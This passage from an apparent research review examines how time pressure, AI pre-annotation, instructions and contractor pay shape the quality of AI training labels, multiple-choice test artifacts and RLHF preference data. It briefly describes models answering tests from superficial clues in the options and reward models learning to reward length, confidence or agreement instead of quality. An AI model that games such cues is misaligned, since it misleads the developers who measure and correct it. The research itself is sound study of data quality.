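Krishna and colleagues argue that a developer with plenty of unlabelled images can tolerate missing some. That is true if the missed images resemble the ones found. If they don't, the training data will contain too few dogs of rare breeds, such as otterhounds. If the developer also treats every unlabelled image as a negative example, the model will learn that otterhounds are not dogs. Krishna and colleagues checked the accuracy of the labels but didn't train a model on them.

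### Order within a session

Shuffling items is useful at ordinary speeds too, because an annotator's judgement of one item can depend on the items before it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found signs of this in three crowdsourced datasets. Someone who has just used a label may be more or less likely to use it again, and a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next one.

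Judgements can also drift over a whole session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues report that annotators became slightly less likely to label text as hateful or offensive as the session went on. Tiredness or getting used to the material could cause such a decline.

If all annotators see the texts in the same order, they will all be a little less likely to flag the later ones, and a vote can't correct this. If each annotator gets a different order, every text comes early for some people and late for others. The dataset will still contain slightly fewer hateful labels than fresh annotators would have given, but the missing labels won't be concentrated in particular texts.

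The order of the questions also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after. Shuffling the tweets does not remove this difference, because the question order affects every tweet. It is hard to say which percentage is closer to the truth without an independent standard for hate speech.

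### Checking a machine's suggestions

In pre-annotation, the annotator sees a possible answer before giving one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people in the United States. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly found in the table, such as the company's indirect emissions in 2020. Participants used a short set of rules on the same screen to decide whether the value was correct.

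The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. This let them decide which suggestions would be wrong. They also had correct answers from experts.

Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers varied three conditions at random. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong suggestions.

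Participants judged about two-thirds of these suggestions correctly. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules, for example about which emissions count. Each of these figures probably comes from one or two tables, so the percentages could easily differ in another set of reports.

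Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a measurable effect. Having to type in corrections made participants reject fewer suggestions, right and wrong alike, but didn't clearly make their labels worse. These participants were slightly more accurate than the others in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

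Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on the subject at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than the sceptics, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how people would have done without them. Someone who doesn't understand the rules may well pick the wrong number even without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot, who found that annotators' errors are more systematic and less random when they correct a machine's labels than when they work alone.

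### Why voting repairs some errors and not others

People who see a dog for a tenth of a second and misidentify it have nine wrong breeds to choose from. Their votes are often split among these, so the correct breed can still get the most votes even if fewer than half choose it. But people who accept the same wrong suggestion all give the same wrong answer. The table applies the majority-vote calculation to the figures from Beck and colleagues, assuming that annotators decide independently.

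| Error in the suggestion | One annotator catches it | Majority of five | Majority of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slip | 82% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| Violation of the rules | 31% | 18% | 6% |

Adding annotators helps with errors that most people notice but makes matters worse when most people miss the error. If fifteen people check a suggestion that breaks the rules, about ten will typically accept it.

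The minority who object can still be useful. If each annotator catches a rule violation 31% of the time, there is an 84% chance that at least one of five will object. A developer could send every disputed item to an expert instead of taking a vote. This would cost more, because annotators also reject some correct suggestions, and the expert would have to review those too. Beck and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a possible sign of a difficult item.

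If reviewers miss a model's errors, the next model can learn them. Suppose a model always reads the wrong year in a certain kind of table, and the developer retrains it on labels that one annotator per table has checked. Since 77% of the new labels are right, a model that learns the most common answer will stop making this error. If the original model instead misapplies a rule, 69% of the new labels repeat its mistake, so the retrained model will keep making it and its suggestions will mislead the next group of annotators in the same way. This example is hypothetical, since Beck and colleagues measured only people's answers and trained no model on them.

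### Advice under time pressure

Developers often combine suggestions with deadlines. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested the combination in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one about 20% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise.

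In the second of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some of them saw a timer on the screen that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer. In the table, an acceptable medicine counts for half credit.

| When people saw the advice | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Flawed advice followed without timers | Flawed advice followed with timers |
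|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Together with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| After giving a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at the start followed significantly more of the flawed recommendations, but they were still much more accurate than hurried people without advice. The advice would clearly help a developer who buys only one label per item. The choice is harder for a developer who buys five and takes a vote, because people with advice tend to go wrong on the same puzzles, while unaided people may make different mistakes. Swaroop and colleagues didn't pool people's answers, so their results don't show whether advice would help in that case.

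A suggestion that people see first acts much like the head start in the drift-diffusion model, and both have a larger effect when people hurry. Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer came first, including their own. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to revise their answer after seeing advice usually relied less on the advice.

In the earlier experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without timers. Those who saw advice at the start followed 56% of the flawed recommendations with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with timers kept up their pace after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden part of the effect. A tight deadline on one batch of labels might therefore affect the next batch.

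Some people relied on the AI much more than others. In both experiments, how often someone followed flawed advice in the first half predicted how often they did so in the second, while personality questionnaires predicted this poorly. A developer could plant a few wrong suggestions early in a session to find the annotators who accept suggestions too readily.

Those annotators might benefit from seeing the suggestion later. Swaroop and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles under time pressure, people who relied heavily on the AI scored 55% if they saw its advice at the start and 70% if they had to answer before seeing it. This was an exploratory analysis, and answering first also took longer.

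Asking people for their own answer before showing them a suggestion doesn't fully protect them from the effects of a deadline. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Haduong and Smith had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them change their answers. People are hardly better than chance at this task, and the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right half the time. Participants earned $0.50 for each correct answer. In one part they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and in another they earned the $0.50 only if they answered within 30 seconds.

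Some participants also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could write one equally fluently for either verdict. In this group, the time limit made people significantly worse at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. The threat of losing money had mixed effects, but it also made this group somewhat worse at rejecting wrong advice. Participants took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and 30 seconds in the other parts of the task, although they could have taken longer under the limit without losing the bonus.

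## Test questions written by crowd workers who save effort

People who write questions for a dataset can write almost anything, unlike people who label photographs from a fixed list of answers. The easiest way to finish the work is to satisfice, which means writing the first acceptable question they think of and reusing the same formula for the next item. Every question may be correct, but when workers repeat a formula thousands of times, they create a regularity in the dataset. Researchers call this regularity an annotation artifact if a model can exploit it without learning the task.

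### Clues in the wording

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found annotation artifacts in SNLI, a large dataset for teaching models to decide whether one sentence is definitely true, might be true, or is definitely false given another. SNLI's developers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the false sentence was that she was *not* taking money for any of her sticks.

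Many workers seem to have used similar methods. They wrote true sentences by using more general words, such as "animal" for "dog", and possible ones by adding a purpose or a detail. For false sentences, they used words like "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. In parallel work, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same kind of test to ten datasets.

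Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models that saw both sentences. The best got 93% right on the items the one-sentence classifier had solved, but only 73% on the rest. The labels were correct. For example, a sentence about a sleeping woman does contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo. Asking more annotators to check the labels would therefore not have helped.

Workers also have habits of their own, and models can learn those too. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 workers, one person wrote 24%. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that telling a model who had written each question raised its accuracy from 52% to 56%. The model's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by workers whose questions were not in its training data than on a random selection of questions. The results for two other datasets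 were mixed.

Gururangan and colleagues suggested that workers use these recipes to write quickly, but they had only the finished sentences to go on.

### Recording people as they write

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, recorded how people worked as well as what they wrote. They recruited 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers read the openings of Wikipedia articles and wrote 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about them, each with four options. The researchers paid a flat $4 for four questions, which they expected to take about 15 minutes.

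The researchers logged each worker's keystrokes and the time spent on each question, leaving out time away from the screen. They then looked for signs of six shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Low time | Working time, in some versions relative to the length of the passage |
| Low effort | Length of the question and options, and amount of typing |
| First option | Whether the correct answer was the first option |
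| Passage ends | Whether the correct answer matched words in the first or last sentence of the passage |
| Repetition | How many words the worker's questions had in common |
| Copying | How much of the passage's wording reappeared, in the same order, in the question or options |

The first-option measure, for example, is based on the assumption that someone who has just thought of a question has the right answer in mind and types it before inventing wrong ones. None of these measures is strong evidence about a single question, since a short question can be excellent. Malaviya and colleagues therefore averaged each measure over all of a worker's questions. They also combined the measures into one score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between workers.

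To check whether the measures reflected a general tendency to take mental shortcuts, the researchers gave the workers cognitive reflection tests, which contain problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. The lamp costs $25, but many people first think of $50, which would make the total $500. Because arithmetic skill affects the scores, the researchers added a verbal test. One of its questions is what place you are in after overtaking the runner in fifth place. The correct answer is fifth, and the tempting one is fourth.

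Of the 59 workers who had written at least five questions, 49 took the tests. The measures correlated moderately with the test scores, and the combined score correlated most strongly. But for three of the six shortcuts, the researchers had tried several versions of the measure and kept the one that correlated best with the tests. With only 49 people, the best of four versions will probably look better than it would in a new group. A low test score may also mean that someone finds this kind of thinking hard, and they may then write simple questions without trying to save effort.

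### Which questions models could guess

Malaviya and colleagues next gave the questions to models that lacked part of the information. Random guessing would score 25%.

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word overlap between each option and the rest of the text | 42% |
| Question and options, without the passage | 42% |
| Question and options, with only the first and last sentences of the passage | 56% |
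| Passage and options, without the question | 59% |

These models did best on questions written by the workers who showed the strongest signs of taking shortcuts. The same was true of one of the researchers, who answered 80% of the questions correctly after seeing each passage for 30 seconds. The pattern also appeared in 1,982 questions that another team collected on passages from many sources, except with the measure of shortcut-taking based on the ends of the passage.

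Across all the workers, time and effort were the weakest predictors of how often the models could guess the answers. Both had only weak correlations, while several other measures had moderate ones. Some of the better predictors measure habits that directly help the models. If the answer to a question is in the last sentence of the passage, a model that reads only the first and last sentences can find it, and copying phrases from the passage helps a model that matches words. These results show that certain habits make questions easy to guess, but they are weak evidence that working fast causes those habits.

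The researchers also read the questions. The quarter of workers who used shortcuts most wrote more questions that had no valid answer, and more that a reader could answer by finding matching words in the passage. The other workers more often wrote questions that required combining several sentences or inferring something the passage didn't state.

### What happened to models trained on the questions

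To see whether these shortcuts affect a trained model, Malaviya and colleagues trained models on questions from the third of workers who showed the strongest signs of each shortcut. They compared these with models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Each training set had between 332 and 415 questions, depending on the measure. They tested each model on the remaining questions.

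| Measure used to choose the workers | Strongest third | Random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Low time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Low effort | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| First option | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Passage ends | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Repetition | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Copying | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Combined score | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Five of the seven comparisons show a loss of three to four points. The figures for random workers are averages over three selections. For low time, the standard deviation across those selections was 1.2 points. The researchers don't report a standard deviation for the other column, so it is hard to tell how much of each gap is due to chance.

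A bigger problem is that the models were tested on different questions. Suppose the choice of training data made no difference, but questions by the fastest third of workers were 9.5 points easier than the rest. A model trained on those workers' questions would be tested only on the other workers' harder questions. A model trained on random workers' questions would be tested on a mix in which about a third were easy, so it would score about 3.2 points higher, which is the whole low-time gap. The real difference in difficulty may be smaller, but there probably is one, because the models with missing information scored higher on shortcut-prone workers' questions.

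Testing both models on the same questions, written by workers outside both groups, would solve this problem. Geva and colleagues instead moved some of an unfamiliar worker's questions from the test into the training data, reasoning that this would help little if the questions were just hard. In two of their datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the models had mostly lacked experience of that worker's habits. In the third, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that difficulty explained the earlier differences there. Malaviya and colleagues don't report such a test.

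The researchers also observed how long people took instead of assigning them a set time. Someone who writes quickly may be careless, practised or already familiar with the subject, and the study can't show what the same person would have written with more time. The researchers found no conditions that led workers to take more shortcuts. Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written made a significant difference.

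The researchers asked people to write no more than 32 questions, so tiredness may not have had time to build up. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found signs of tiredness in a longer labelling job. Its three annotators gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average at the start, and 1.7 to 1.9 times in later batches. The trend was clear for two of them, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where those two had more long runs. But the group was small, and labelling may tire people differently from writing.

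### Workers or their instructions

All the workers in Malaviya and colleagues' study had the same task, so differences in the instructions can't explain why some wrote easier questions than others. The instructions could still explain habits that the workers shared, since those can't be found by comparing one worker with another.

SNLI's guidelines included an example about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the false one had the pets sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest clues that a sentence was true. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers.

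Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't Blame the Annotator* that workers commonly follow patterns in the examples they are given. For each of 14 datasets, they identified the most frequent phrase pattern in the instructions' examples. On average, it appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the items workers wrote. Workers sometimes used the pattern more often than the examples did. In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a passage refers to, "What is the name" appeared in about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the workers' questions.

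A pattern may also be common because it suits the task. Any set of questions about how long events last will contain many that begin "How long". To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the duration questions began "How long", and without them 38% still did. For questions in the style of Quoref, 32% asked "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. This is direct evidence that examples affect the questions people write, but only ten students took part, and all of them study language processing.

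Repeated patterns can limit what a model learns. Parmar and colleagues trained the model T5 only on items with the dominant pattern. On average, it scored 55.9 out of 100 on new items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it. When they trained it on all the items, the gap shrank to four points. Larger models had smaller gaps.

Workers may imitate the examples in their instructions to save effort, because imitation is an easy way to write a question. An experiment could separate the two causes by randomly assigning workers to a tight or a generous time limit, and to instructions with or without examples. If saving effort is the main cause, the tight limit should produce more artifacts even without examples. If the examples are the main cause, replacing them should change the artifacts under either time limit. If people copy examples mainly when they are in a hurry, the examples should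 matter most under the tight limit. Parmar and colleagues varied only the examples, and Malaviya and colleagues varied neither the examples nor the time limit. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, also trace much annotator bias to the instructions, but their paper reviews earlier work and adds no new data.

Strong artifacts can arise without any wish to save effort. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers. The models aren't paid by the item and have no reason to hurry, yet a classifier that saw only the second sentence identified the right label for 86% to 96% of their sentences, compared with 72% for the human ones.

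The instructions explain only some of these artifacts. "Someone" and "catch", two of the clues in one model's sentences, came from an example in the prompt. But GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentences, usually to contradict a caption, and that phrase doesn't seem to have come from the prompt. Proebsting and Poliak sampled from the models at a temperature of 0.75, which favours the most probable phrases and may have added to the repetition.

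### Artifacts in recent tests

Developers now often have language models write the wrong options for multiple-choice tests, and this seems to leave more clues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It got 39% right on MMLU, a widely used test with questions from human exams, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options instead of four, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options.

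This shows that the options contain clues, but a chatbot that can see the question may not use them. A high score without the question also doesn't always mean the test is bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 56% on a test of school science. The researchers read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote while answering. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, such as which number looked messiest, but in many it tried to work out the missing question.

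When the models guessed the hidden question and then chose the right option, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong option. Working out a hidden question takes knowledge of the subject, unlike noticing that false sentences often contain "nobody". However, the models may have seen some of the questions in training, and their explanations may not show how they reached their answers.

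Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that deleting every question a model can answer from the options alone might not fix the problem. If a developer deletes all the false sentences that contain "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence is true or possible.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried the repair on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, eight times in random order, and removed the questions it got right five times or more. Haiku then scored 20% on the remaining 8,128 questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right from the options alone. Most of the other models he tested scored close to chance.

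GPT-5.6 may know more Ukrainian law. The options are complete legal statements, so a model that knows the law can sometimes pick the correct one without seeing the question. Ovcharov, who works for a legal AI company, says exam writers write the wrong options under time pressure, but he has no data on how these writers worked. On another law exam, where the options only referred to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", models did no better than chance without the question.

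Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the correct one. In their tests, recent models checked answers about as consistently as human graders. This method removes any clues in the options, but a question that copies its wording from a passage is still easy to answer by matching words.

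## Task timers and pay in commercial data work

In most experiments on annotation so far, researchers set the conditions and could check the answers. AI companies usually buy annotation from outside contractors, and little about these arrangements is public. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that large technology companies usually don't disclose which suppliers they use. She adds that these companies can affect working conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines, even when they don't employ the workers. Most public information about time limits therefore comes from the workers.

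The most detailed account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Many were raters, who compare search results or grade a chatbot's answers. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

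The two organisations found respondents through social media and worker networks. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. Some figures are also inconsistent; the share of independent contractors, for example, is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey is still good evidence that the conditions it describes exist at several large contractors.

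### When the time runs out

Contractors often set an average estimated time for each kind of task. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet these estimates, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

The penalty for exceeding a time limit varies. One Telus worker said they had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. As this worker understood it, someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave, and earned nothing if it didn't.

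Workers may also hurry because they don't know what the contractor expects. Only 14% of respondents said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. One worker on a Google project recalled a manager saying that workers would lose their jobs if they didn't finish tasks faster.

Short time limits go back at least to Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to assess one of Bard's answers.

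Some companies also monitor workers closely. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman who worked on Meta's AI systems for the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi. She described a biometric check-in, attendance-tracking software, and a separate Meta system that recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Software can measure how fast people work, but someone has to check their answers to measure accuracy.

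### What different pay rules reward

Suppose a contractor expects a task to take five minutes and pays $1.25 for it, equivalent to $15 an hour. One annotator spends ten minutes on each task and gets 90% right, while another spends four minutes and gets 75% right. The hourly wage is the survey's median, and the other numbers are illustrative. The table shows what each annotator earns per hour.

| Pay rule | Ten minutes per task | Four minutes per task |
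|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay for all time worked | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Fixed pay per task | $7.50 | $18.75 |
| Hourly pay for at most five minutes per task | $7.50 | $15.00 |
| Fixed pay per task, nothing after five minutes | $0 | $18.75 |

With fixed pay per task, the hurried annotator earns two and a half times as much as the careful one in the same time. The buyer pays $1.25 for each answer from either annotator, but more of the hurried annotator's answers are wrong. If hurried annotators' errors are independent, the majority answer from five of them is right about 90% of the time. The buyer would then pay $6.25 to match the accuracy of one careful $1.25 answer.

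Refusing to pay for wrong answers doesn't remove the incentive to rush. Even if the contractor caught every error, the hurried annotator would earn $14.06 an hour and the careful one $6.75. If the contractor checked one task in ten, it would have to fine workers about $34 for each error it caught, as well as withholding pay for the task, for both annotators to earn the same.

A suspension can easily cost a worker more than that. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. The threat of suspension gives workers a strong reason to pass the contractor's checks, but this improves accuracy only to the extent that the checks measure it.

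Hourly pay for all time worked removes the reward for rushing, but also the reward for working efficiently, which may be why contractors combine it with time limits and monitoring. A limit does little harm when extra time wouldn't improve the answer, as with the handwritten digits in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The risk is greater when a contractor sets one limit for tasks that vary widely in length. The former Outlier worker described getting five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback.

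### Skipping tasks and asking the chatbot

More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because the time limit was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping can improve the data if the task goes to someone with more time or knowledge. But if everyone has the same limit, long tasks may go to the people least willing to skip them, or go unlabeled. The dataset would then contain too few long videos and documents, much as Krishna and colleagues' fast method could miss unusual dogs. The survey did not cover what happened to the skipped tasks.

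Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes how Google restricted the skipping of prompts, a change TechCrunch reported in December 2024. GlobalLogic's raters were previously supposed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines required them to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is reasonable if Google keeps those ratings separate from accuracy ratings. If it combines them in a single score, a neatly formatted wrong answer may score well because the rater couldn't spot the error.

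Andrew Lauzon, a former GlobalLogic rater, described another shortcut in an interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote. He said raters were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something and finish in five minutes, instead of doing their own research. If Gemini had also written the answer they were rating, it might repeat any mistake in it and seem to confirm it. Other raters who asked Gemini would probably get the same wrong confirmation, so a majority vote would not correct the mistake.

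Workers complained about training and instructions as well as time. Almost half the respondents said that several times a week or more they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. The survey can't separate the effects of time limits, training and instructions, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not check any labels. A contractor could measure the timer's effect by randomly giving some workers longer for the same tasks and comparing both groups' answers with an expert's.

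### Specialists and general workers

Pay varies widely between kinds of work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, quotes a woman in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task on five platforms. It also found that Outlier listed expert work at $30 to $50 an hour. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

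Specialists often have far more time per task. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes people who work through Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. On one project, they spent several hours on each task, writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer good.

Some specialists are happy with the arrangement. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours of work for Mercor as from 40 hours at her regular job. She and her colleagues write tasks based on fictional cases, and a separate team reviews the AI's answers. But someone who does this work after a full day at another job may be tired even if the tasks aren't timed.

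High hourly pay doesn't guarantee steady work. A writer in the 凤凰网 article enjoyed her first Mercor project, but Mercor paused it after two days and then cancelled it. When another offer came with 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. In the second job, she graded chatbot conversations for instruction-following and suitable tone. Fear of losing the work could have affected her grades, but nobody has measured whether it did.

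Time limits may also be getting tighter in specialist work. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on platforms that offer it, and according to Infobae, nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. The accounts are consistent, but they don't show how common these changes are among the tens of thousands of people who do this work.

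An academic who interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia reports in Mint that American platforms generally pay when workers submit a task, while Chinese companies often pay only after approving it. Payment on approval gives workers a reason to be accurate, but they can lose hours of pay if a reviewer wrongly rejects their work.

### What the companies say

Google told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, hurried ratings don't directly train the model, but they can still mislead Google about which version is better. For example, if raters had time to notice only an answer's style, the version with the better style would get higher ratings even if it made more factual errors.

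Raters' mistakes may also enter training indirectly. RecentlyHeard's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reprints a 2025 *Wired* report on the dismissal of more than 200 contractors. Internal documents seen by *Wired* suggested that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a Google system to rate answers automatically. Such a system could learn the raters' shared mistakes and apply them to far more answers than people could grade.

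Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025).

Scale AI told AFP that its pay bands are clear and that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. In a California case over unpaid wages and expenses, Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to a $12.5 million settlement but denied breaking the law. The judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026, according to Infobae. In a separate Texas lawsuit, workers allege that Mercor monitored their screens and deducted hours before paying them. If so, specialists on hourly pay may face much the same incentive as the Telus worker who expected to be paid for only five minutes of a ten-minute task.

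### Could strain push raters the same way?

Poor working conditions might change what raters prefer as well as how many mistakes they make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour chatbot answers that comfort and validate the user immediately, even when another answer is better. They focus mainly on distress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, and do not claim that deadlines have the same effect.

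They describe the change with a simple formula. Let p be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the more comforting of two answers, f the share of comparisons that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability. Then

average probability = p + f × δ

Suppose unstrained raters choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, a fifth of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points. The average rises to 53%, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions won't bring it back to 50%, even if raters judge independently. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the alternative.

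Training the chatbot can enlarge this small advantage. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If λ is 0.1, two answers that started out equally likely end up with probabilities of about 77% and 23%.

When raters who share a workplace tend to give similar answers, a large dataset also contains less information than its size suggests. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

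All these numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any effect of strain on preferences. They acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. Companies may also train chatbots to be warm on purpose, so a chatbot's warmth is not evidence that its raters were distressed.

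In their proposed pilot study, the researchers would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of its training. Some prompts concern grief or loneliness, and others are neutral requests for information. The researchers would measure features such as how early each answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it turns to practical advice. The pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable, but it can't test how strain affects people, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings used to train Tulu 3.

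A direct test would need records of what each rater had been working on and for how long. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the preference datasets available to researchers usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. Contractors that time and monitor their workers may already have some of these records. Researchers could also have people compare the same answers under neutral and stressful conditions, although they would need ethical approval to expose anyone to distressing material. Checking a reward model against more choices by the same raters would not reveal the bias, because those choices would contain it too.

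## Comparisons of chatbot answers made with limited attention

To compare two long chatbot answers well, an annotator has to work out what the user wanted, read both answers in full, check their facts, notice what each one leaves out, and weigh their faults against each other. Checking a single claim can take longer than reading the whole answer. An annotator who lacks the time or the will to do this can still pick a winner by length, fluency, a confident tone, or agreement with the user, which are all quick to notice.

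All these cues have some connection with quality. A longer answer may be more complete, and an answer that agrees with the user may be correct, since users are often right. Relying on a cue is therefore a reasonable heuristic for a hurried person, but a reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward the cue instead of quality.

### What annotators read and skip

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read before choosing. The text was blurred except under the cursor, so mouse movements gave a rough record of which words each person looked at. The prompt and the two answers came to 356 words on average.

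Annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers. In 54% of trials, they went back to something they had already read. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Someone who reads this way can easily miss an error near the end of an answer or a mismatch with what the user asked for.

Annotators who reread tended to agree more with each other, while agreement was lower when reading times were long. As with slow chess moves, a long reading time may be a sign of a hard comparison. Annotators had to move a cursor over blurred text to read it, which is laborious and may have made them skip more than usual. But the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, and many chatbot answers are far longer than the ones they used.

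### Confident answers

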